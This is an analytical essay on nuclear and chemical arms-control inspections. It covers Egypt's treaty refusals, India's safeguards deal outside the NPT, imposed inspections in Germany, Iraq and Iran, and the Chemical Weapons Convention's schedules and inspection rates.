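In November 2026, the UAE renewed its support for a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, according to Al-Ittihad's *الإمارات تجدد التزامها بإنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية* (2026). The Arab Group told the 2026 review conference that joining the Protocol is each state's sovereign decision, as UN Transcripts' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) records. Arab governments can therefore agree that each state has the right to refuse the Protocol, even if some choose to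 join it.

Israel's exemption cannot by itself explain Egypt's refusal, since Jordan and the UAE signed the protocol despite it. Egypt has led the campaign for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East for half a century, so signing would probably look more like a retreat for Egypt than it did for Jordan or the UAE.

### The chemical weapons test

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) helps show whether Egypt objects to unequal rules or to inequality between states in its region. The CWC applies the same prohibitions and inspection rules to every party, so a government that objected only to the NPT's two classes of states should find it acceptable.

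Egypt has never signed the Additional Protocol. According to the Acronym Institute, when the CWC opened for signature in 1993, Egypt announced that it would not join until Israel joined the NPT. It also pressed the rest of the Arab League to take the same position. Its record on other treaties is similar. The dates below come from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*.

| Treaty | Who must admit inspectors | Egypt's position |
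|---|---|---|
| NPT | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Ratified in 1981 |
| CWC | Every party | Never signed |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Every party, once it is in force | Signed in 1996, not ratified |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody, as it has no inspection system | Signed in 1972, not ratified |

Egypt ratified the treaty with unequal rules but has not ratified three treaties with equal rules, including one with no inspections. Its foreign minister linked ratification of the test ban to the possibility of Israel joining the NPT, according to Arab News' *Egypt Sets Terms for Signing CTBT*. This is strong evidence that Egypt's main objection is to inequality in the region rather than to unequal inspection rules.

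Another possible explanation for Egypt's refusal to join the CWC is that it still has chemical weapons, which it would have to declare and destroy as a member. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s and, according to an old FAS profile, almost certainly still had mustard gas and phosgene when the profile was written. The two explanations may overlap, because Egypt could want chemical weapons as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear ones. They are hard to tell apart while Israel stays outside the NPT, since under either one Egypt would stay outside the CWC.

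The chemical boycott has failed as a way to pressure Israel. By 2002, thirteen Arab League members had joined the CWC, and only seven others still shared Egypt's policy. All seven have since joined, leaving Egypt as the only League member outside the convention. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but has not ratified it, and its officials have said it will not ratify before its neighbours do, according to The Forward's *Israel Won’t Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*.

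Egypt and Israel could in principle join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) together, which would be a much more equal exchange than Egypt accepting the Additional Protocol in return for Israeli nuclear disarmament. But Egypt has made Israeli membership of the NPT a condition for joining the CWC, so Israel's ratification of the CWC alone would not be enough.

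## What did India gain by rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

India has nuclear weapons, buys uranium abroad and decides which of its own reactors the IAEA may inspect. No non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has that combination. India reached this position by refusing to sign the treaty in 1968, testing a nuclear device in 1974 and then going without most nuclear trade for more than thirty years.

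### "Nuclear apartheid"

In 1965 India called for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would stop making nuclear weapons and start reducing their stocks, while other states promised not to acquire any. That November the UN General Assembly asked for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups. But the 1968 treaty required the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and India stayed out.

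The best-known statement of India's case came thirty years later, after the country tested five more devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, asked in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer. He also pointed out that many states without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally that had them. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia lacked such protection.

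Singh's essay also gives a reason based on security rather than fairness. China attacked India in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. After that test, Singh wrote, no responsible Indian leader could rule out doing the same. India looked for international security guarantees and found none. By the 1990s it also believed that China was helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

An equal treaty would have met the objection of principle. It would have met the security concern only if China had joined and disarmed.

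India's record on other treaties gives the principle some support. As Singh noted, India was an original party to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, two of the equal treaties that Egypt has not ratified. But India rejected the nuclear test ban in 1996, even though it prohibits tests by every party, for the first time citing its own national security as a reason. Singh objected that the ban preserved the lead of states that had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. The complaint about unequal effects is fair, but a government that simply wanted to test would have made it too.

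Some Indian critics did not believe the argument from principle. A commentary in Himal Southasian said that the nuclear threat to India had decreased before the tests and that fighting "nuclear apartheid" was not the real motive. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential and to a strong public desire for international recognition.

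Singh's essay shows that second motive. He declared that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that others had no right to grant or withhold that status. He still wanted universal disarmament, but until it came he claimed a place for India among the privileged nuclear powers. He said very little about inspectors. India mainly objected to giving up the bomb, and inspection mattered mostly because comprehensive safeguards under the NPT would have come with that.

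### The cost of staying out

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the test gave other governments a reason to tighten their control over nuclear supplies, as IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any state without comprehensive safeguards, except the five nuclear-weapon states. India could not accept such safeguards and keep its weapons programme.

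Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, wrote that spent American fuel had been piling up for nearly 40 years at Tarapur, an American-built power station near Mumbai. Even after the United States agreed that India could reprocess the fuel, India first had to build a new plant for the purpose, under IAEA safeguards.

India kept building reactors, most of them its own versions of a Canadian design, but its mines could not supply enough uranium. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity.

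Later figures give a rough idea of what India had been missing. Reactors using imported fuel generated 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 and 39.2 billion in 2024–25, according to a table published by India's Parliament. Construction World's *India Expands Nuclear Power Capacity* reports total nuclear generation of 56.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024–25, so imported fuel provided about 69% of it. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to supply the power station now at Kudankulam in Tamil Nadu.

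### The separation plan and the waiver

On 18 July 2005, President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a deal. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. The United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India, which it wanted as a partner as China's power grew.

In its separation plan of March 2006, India offered 14 of its 22 power reactors for inspection, according to Rajiv, an analyst at an Indian defence institute. India excluded the other eight, along with its fast breeder reactors, its enrichment plants and the facilities for its nuclear submarines.

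Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy commission, openly gave the reason when a journalist asked whether the weapons programme needed more plutonium than its two dedicated reactors could make. He said that it did, and that the extra would come from power reactors. *India ratifies an additional protocol* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) quotes the exchange and estimates that the eight reactors could produce 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is about 156 significant quantities, though plutonium from normal power generation is harder to use in a bomb.

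The IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement for India on 1 August 2008, and on 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring comprehensive safeguards. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the end, when India publicly repeated its promise not to test again.

### How India's safeguards agreement works

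Under the *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India chooses which facilities to place under IAEA safeguards "on the basis of its sole determination". It notifies the agency of each one by letter, and safeguards apply from the day the IAEA receives the letter. The agency cannot add a facility itself, so it can inspect an enrichment plant only if India offers one.

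Safeguards also follow material. They cover imported items if the supply contract requires it, and any plutonium that a listed reactor makes. If India moves such material into an unlisted plant, that plant comes under safeguards while the material is there. This prevents India from buying foreign uranium, irradiating it in a civilian reactor and extracting the plutonium for weapons.

Inspection at a listed plant can be intensive. The agreement limits the number of routine visits to a reactor according to how much nuclear material it holds, handles or could produce in a year, measured in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are the same as ordinary kilograms. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors have a right of access at all times. A small 220-megawatt reactor makes about 117 kilograms of plutonium a year, at the rate the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates for the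 unlisted reactors.

India cannot easily withdraw a plant from safeguards. They end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that the plant can no longer be used for nuclear work relevant to safeguards. The agreement has no clause that lets India leave it unilaterally. Rajasthan 1, an old reactor that India leaves out of its count of operating plants, was still on the IAEA's list of safeguarded facilities for 2023.

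The preamble seems to offer a way out, stating that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted, but the agreement never defines these measures. The nearest operative clause only has India report to the IAEA if a supplier's breach disrupts a listed plant. Chellaney called the phrase cosmetic in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008) and said that India's obligations would be irrevocable. The government told parliament in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018) that the agreement had "adequate provisions" for ending safeguards at a facility.

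Chellaney seems closer to the truth, because a vague line in a preamble is a weak basis for overriding a specific rule about when safeguards end. The line probably helped the government defend the deal at home, and it would give India something to cite in a dispute. If India removed a reactor from safeguards during a fuel cut-off, the IAEA's Board could find India in non-compliance, but suppliers would already have used their strongest penalty.

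India's Additional Protocol, in force since 25 July 2014, adds very little to its obligations. The model protocol has 30 reporting duties, but according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the only new one India accepted is to report large exports of uranium and thorium to states without nuclear weapons. India's protocol also gives inspectors no complementary access. In a leaked 2009 cable, the American ambassador to the IAEA reported that the draft was weaker than even the Russian and Chinese protocols, and that IAEA staff thought it set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

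| | Non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT | Nuclear-weapon state | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safeguards cover | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Plants the IAEA picks from the state's list | Plants India lists, and imports sold on that condition |
| Can the state withdraw a working plant? | No | Yes | No |
| Complementary access | Yes, if it has a protocol | Varies from broad to none | None |
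| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden, as India is outside the NPT |

India's duties at a listed plant are therefore heavier than those under a voluntary offer agreement. Elsewhere in the country it has almost none.

### What is under safeguards now

Hiroshima Prefecture gives the IAEA's count for 2024 as 11 power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two storage sites. The figure of 11 understates the number of reactors because the agency counts a pair as one entry. The names on its 2023 list cover 22 reactors, some still under construction. India's own list is longer because it counts each unit separately. In August 2020 it had 29 facilities, including 20 reactors, according to the IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020). The agency published another addition in January 2023, evidently for two more reactors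 at Kudankulam, and its index lists none after that.

India had 24 operating power reactors in 2026, according to Eastern Mirror's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity*. Sixteen were under safeguards, including Rajasthan 7, which entered service in 2025. The other eight, which India kept out of safeguards in 2006, had about 27% of the total capacity.

The biggest recent change was the start-up in April 2026 of a reactor outside the list, the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, according to Punjab Kesari's *IAEA Director General praises India’s major nuclear milestone at Kalpakkam* (2026). A breeder makes more fissile material than it consumes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that this one could produce up to 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, or about 17 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's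 director general, praised the achievement and, when asked about the lack of safeguards, called it "part of the strategic equation in the subcontinent", according to NDTV's *Safe And Sound*.

In Pakistan, the Daily Times complained that staying outside the NPT lets India choose which facilities inspectors see. *When Praise Outpaces Safeguards*, published in Pakistan's The Diplomatic Insight, called India's breeder reactor a structural fault in the non-proliferation system and counted 11 Indian reactors without safeguards, including the breeder and two at Kaiga that are not yet operating. Pakistan also keeps its weapons facilities closed to the IAEA and has no Additional Protocol, so its complaint is strongest about the exemption that only India received.

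### Did refusing pay?

A treaty member could easily argue that India gained by staying out. In 1995 the NPT's parties agreed that new nuclear supply should go only to states that accepted comprehensive safeguards and renounced nuclear weapons. Access to that supply was one of the few clear advantages of membership. In 2008 the suppliers, all of them NPT parties, granted a waiver that gave India the same access, though it had done neither. Egypt had objected to nuclear cooperation with non-members the year before. A state such as Brazil, which gave up its weapons programme and put all its nuclear material under safeguards, could reasonably feel foolish.

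Defenders of the deal reply that it put more of India's industry under inspection. Before the deal, only six Indian reactors were under safeguards, all imported. India has since placed 16 more under safeguards. Four are Russian-supplied and would have needed safeguards anyway, but the other 12 are Indian-built, and nobody could have compelled India to open them to inspection. Sethi stresses in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* that India carried out its separation plan on schedule.

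But more inspection did not tighten the limits on India's weapons. Imported uranium fuels the reactors under safeguards, while the others run on uranium from Indian mines, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022). Every tonne that India buys for a civilian reactor can therefore free a tonne of its own uranium for the reactors that inspectors never visit. Although the safeguards prevent India from using foreign fuel directly in bombs, they cannot stop those imports from helping its weapons programme indirectly.

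Had India signed the NPT, it could have imported reactors and fuel all along. The 2008 waiver mostly restored trade that India had lost by refusing. The lasting gain from staying out was the arsenal. Whether that was worth three decades of scarce uranium depends on how much safer the weapons have made India, which cannot be determined from the inspection record.

The waiver also brought less than India hoped. No American or French reactor has joined the safeguards list since 2009, partly because foreign suppliers feared India's law on liability for accidents. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China objected that India was not in the NPT. India still could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off.

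Other governments would find India's route hard to copy. Pakistan and Israel also refused the treaty and built weapons, and the suppliers gave neither of them a waiver. India's huge market and its usefulness to Washington as a counterweight to China probably mattered more than its refusal to sign or its good record on exports. The deal has not led to mass withdrawal from the NPT. IDSA counted as many parties in 2026 as in 2022.

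## Do inspections imposed on defeated or accused states work?

India could refuse inspection because no one could force it to accept. Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 had just lost wars, and the victors gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in both countries. Each lost most of the weapons the victors wanted to destroy, but neither government cooperated willingly for long. Iran is harder to classify because it agreed to unusually close inspection in 2015, but a decade later Israel and the United States bombed plants that the IAEA had been inspecting.

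### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, poison gas and military aircraft. Germany had no part in drafting these terms. Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, made up largely of French and British officers, checked that Germany complied. They could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, according to the treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Germany also had to pay the commissions' costs, which came to nearly 29 million gold marks.

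Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspection visits, or about 28 a day while inspections were running. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

The Treaty of Versailles took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, the German army demobilised without supervision and hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, so the inspectors arrived too late to know what was missing. The treaty also failed to define "war material". *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) quotes one British general who wondered whether a field kitchen counted. Another complained that practically the same machines made sporting and military rifles.

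Inside Germany, much of the resistance was petty. Liaison officers would fail to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. In 1922 crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels.

The Allies responded by paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they exposed, using money from the German government. The military commission claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, roughly one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.

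More serious evasion took place abroad, where the inspectors had no rights. In March 1922 the German army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft company Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. German forces also trained pilots and worked on tanks and poison gas there, while the navy subsidised a submarine design office in The Hague.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from research on captured German documents that the inspectors missed no significant evasion. That may be true within Germany, but Germany's military work in the Soviet Union became public only in late 1926, when German Social Democrats leaked it to the *Manchester Guardian*. The Allies did nothing because by then they cared more about good relations with Germany.

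A general inspection in 1924 and 1925 found that Germany was complying in 95% of cases, but not all the violations were minor, since the army had revived the General Staff under another name. The Allies kept their troops in the northern Rhineland past the January 1925 withdrawal deadline, and in June they promised to leave once Germany had corrected a list of violations. That October the arms maker Krupp finally began to demolish its gunmaking plants. The troops were gone by the end of January 1926, although some violations remained.

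The military commission left on 31 January 1927. One of the last disputes was about new fortifications on Germany's eastern border. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of them, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28.

After inspectors left Germany in 1927, the League of Nations could still order an inspection by majority vote, but it never did. In March 1935 Hitler openly reintroduced conscription, a violation of the Treaty of Versailles that could be detected without inspections. Britain responded three months later by signing a naval agreement that let Germany exceed the treaty's limits.

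The inspections helped keep Germany weak for more than a decade, but they could not make the Allies act once the country rearmed. Tanner doubts that the soldiers Germany trained secretly in the 1920s made much difference later, and thinks the weapons research was more serious.

Tanner also judges that the humiliation eventually did more harm than the disarmament did good. But he blames the failed peace more on the other powers, which did not disarm. The treaty had presented German disarmament as a step towards "a general limitation of armaments of all nations", so Germans could complain much as Brazil now does about the NPT.

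### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council passed in April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and a team from the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming.

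The Washington Institute explains that Iraq was supposed to declare everything and inspectors were supposed to check the declaration. But Iraq's first declaration, later that April, denied having biological weapons. The inspectors themselves had to find much of what Iraq was hiding.

The first confrontations came quickly. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September, more than 40 inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme, so guards held them in a Baghdad car park for four days.

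After an early standoff, the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA went to Baghdad to discuss the problem. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein correctly concluded from this that blocking inspectors carried little risk. His officials could delay a team for an hour or two while others cleared the site, and the worst he faced was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes.

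The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* credits UNSCOM and the IAEA with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities without its full cooperation. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons itself in the summer of 1991. It kept poor records of this, so it could not later prove that those weapons were gone.

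Iraq's biological weapons programme took longest to expose. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to culture bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could need, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents.

A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. It also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which inspectors had missed for four years.

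Kamel told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. This was largely true, but few people were inclined to believe him because the documents had just shown how much Iraq had lied. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the problem this created for Iraq's leaders. Sanctions stayed if they kept denying everything, but revealing more gave other governments new reasons to keep them.

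Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a talk by Braut-Hegghammer. Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer attributes this partly to the leadership's poor control over its subordinates.

UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping operation to collect information for its own purposes. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying for Washington. Looking for weapons was hard to separate from spying on the regime, because the organisations that guarded Saddam were also the ones that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons. Information collected to find the weapons could easily help someone who wanted to attack Saddam.

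Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and with its monitoring in October. The inspectors withdrew on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

### The inspectors' second chance

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their own governments, partly in response to the spying scandal. Six months later, efforts to resume inspections were still at an impasse, according to Ritter's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000).

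The Council had offered Iraq a poor bargain. If Iraq cooperated, the Council would suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time. Each renewal needed a vote, so every four months the United States could have ended the relief with a veto.

Iraq also needed sanctions relief less by then. Since late 1996, a UN programme had let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, and the government had found ways to profit illicitly from it.

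Iraq dropped its refusal to readmit inspectors in September 2002 because the United States was threatening to invade. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* reports that Iraq also demanded the same disarmament rules for Israel. In November the Security Council ignored that demand in Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors immediate access to every site, including Saddam's palaces, and warned of "serious consequences".

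Saddam may have had a motive besides fear of invasion. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he may have hoped for a concrete promise to lift sanctions if the inspectors found nothing within a set period.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. It found some empty chemical warheads but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. It also found that a new type of missile flew farther than 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said in March 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March.

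The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no militarily significant stocks. But it concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

UNMOVIC had thus found very little because inspections and sanctions had largely disarmed Iraq, but they had not convinced other governments of it. A disarmed country that obstructs inspectors can look much like an armed one. American analysts assumed that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons, as The Foreign Service Journal explains.

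### Iran and the bombed plants

The Security Council imposed nuclear demands and sanctions on Iran from 2006, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In the 2015 deal with the major powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and far more inspection than an ordinary safeguards agreement requires, and in return other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. They could monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which was a response to Iraq. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, five of the deal's eight members could require it to open the site within 24 days of the first request.

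Iran kept within the deal's main limits until July 2019, over a year after the United States left the deal and began restoring its own sanctions. It then exceeded those limits step by step, and in February 2021 it ended the additional inspections. The IAEA could still visit declared plants but could no longer follow the production of new centrifuges.

Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and Iran had not explained them to the inspectors' satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over these sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

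The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). No inspectorate could have done this without Iran's agreement. But the IAEA lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency should normally check such material every month.

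Iran had also just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began but had to cancel, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Britain, France and Germany then threatened to restore UN sanctions. The 2015 deal had a procedure for doing this that no government could veto, and the three started it in August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections, but the sanctions returned later that month and Iran eventually abandoned the Cairo agreement. Iran, Russia and China say the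 restored sanctions have no legal force.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were among the sites hit in the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The conflict stopped all IAEA fieldwork in Iran in February. Fieldwork resumed in early June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station, Grossi told the Board in an IAEA statement (2026).

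On 10 June, the Board responded to the wider lack of access by adopting the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), with 21 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions. The text called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to provide information and access, wording that overrides a state's objections. Iran still kept the bombed sites closed, and the dispute also caused difficulties at the 2026 NPT review conference.

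The situation had changed little by November 2026, when Bushehr was the only site that inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and noted that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to a visit.

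Iran's fear is reasonable, because its enemies have bombed its nuclear sites and could use information about where the uranium is now. But a government that wanted to keep the material for a bomb would cite the same fear. The IAEA has suggested "incremental steps" towards inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. These seem a sensible way to test Iran's explanation, although even the first would require Iran to trust the agency with sensitive information.

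### Threats, attacks and relief

Coercion can impose inspections without a government's consent, but it is a poor substitute for the government's help. Inspectors need someone to tell them what existed, where it went and who worked on it. When the government won't do this, they have to rely on other sources. The Allies paid informers in Germany, and UNSCOM used a defector and foreign intelligence in Iraq. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran cited the offer in a letter to the IAEA about protecting confidential information. These methods can work, but they give the inspected government a better reason to treat inspectors as spies.

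Threats, attacks and offers of relief also had quite different effects on inspection.

| Date | Pressure or offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1921 | The Allies threaten to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland | Germany carries out most of the disarmament terms by autumn |
| January 1923 | France and Belgium occupy the Ruhr | Inspection almost stops until September 1924 |
| June 1925 | The Allies offer to leave the northern Rhineland | Germany corrects many of the listed violations |
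| December 1998 | The United States and Britain bomb Iraq | Iraq admits no UN disarmament inspectors for almost four years |
| July 2015 | The major powers offer Iran relief from sanctions | Iran accepts much closer inspection |
| Autumn 2002 | The United States threatens to invade Iraq | Iraq readmits inspectors |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iran | Iran keeps the bombed sites closed |

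Threats sometimes got inspectors in, while attacks tended to reduce their access. This makes sense because a government can avoid a threatened attack by complying, but it cannot undo one that has already happened. Some cases fit this pattern imperfectly. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations rather than disarmament, and Iraq had stopped cooperating before the 1998 bombing. In 2025, the threat of sanctions got Iran to sign an agreement but not to open the bombed plants to inspectors.

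Threats are also hard to sustain. The United States could not keep an invasion force next to Iraq indefinitely, and the Allies soon disagreed about whether to keep threatening Germany. A promise of relief can last longer if the other side believes it.

Iraq had little reason to believe that disarming would end sanctions. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift them while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. According to The Foreign Service Journal, senior Iraqis repeatedly asked what it would take to restore relations with Washington but never got a direct answer. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that the main obstacle to full openness was the difficulty of convincing Baghdad that sanctions could ever end.

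This explains Iraq's later behaviour better than it explains its first lies. Iraq submitted its false declaration in April 1991, a month before Bush spoke and weeks after the Council had promised to end the oil ban in return for disarmament. A credible promise to lift sanctions would probably have brought more cooperation after 1995, when Iraq had few weapons left to hide. But lifting them might also have given Saddam the money and freedom to rearm. The Foreign Service Journal notes that nobody really expected him to keep complying once sanctions ended, or expected the Council to restore them once its members had profitable oil contracts.

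A believable prospect of an end to sanctions or occupation seems to have mattered more for obtaining cooperation than the use of force. Force did matter for disarmament, since military defeat let inspectors into Germany and Iraq. Inspectors can also lose leverage once relief is granted. The Allies withdrew from the northern Rhineland, and then withdrew the inspectors, while Germany was still breaking the treaty.

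The 2015 deal with Iran provided for some inspections to continue for decades and made it easy to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's only real remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, including those on inspection.

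## Does the Chemical Weapons Convention show that equal rules are accepted more readily?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, has no privileged class of members. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, but they had to declare and destroy them just as Albania did. The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) praised the convention because, unlike the NPT, it does not create "a world of chemical apartheid".

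The size of the CWC's membership is weak evidence that states accept inspection more readily when the same rules apply to everyone. The CWC had 193 parties by the end of 2024, but the NPT, which sets different rules for two classes of member, has 191.

### One ban and three lists

Every party promises never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Parties that have them must declare and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the work. Eight states have declared stocks: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that the OPCW does not name, at that state's request. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* lists South Korea among the states with declared stocks.

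According to the OPCW (2025) report on its work in 2024, inspectors had verified by July 2023 that all 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category of declared weapons had been destroyed. The original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and neither was penalized for being late.

The convention also covers civilian industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. It sorts the chemicals that matter most into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, as the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) explains. A fourth category covers other plants that make organic chemicals.

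Thiodiglycol, for example, is a Schedule 2 chemical used in inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets its reporting threshold at one tonne, so if a company makes 800 kilograms in a year for ink, the government has nothing to declare. If output rises to six tonnes, the government must declare the plant. At 12 tonnes, the plant passes the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. It stays liable to inspection for three more years even if output falls, because the rule also covers production in the previous three calendar years.

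Inspectors can then arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours, at most twice a year. They check the plant's records against its declaration and look for signs that it is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The thresholds are the same in every country.

The chance of a visit depends heavily on the type of plant. The last column of the table below shows how long it would take to visit every site once at the 2024 rate.

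| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

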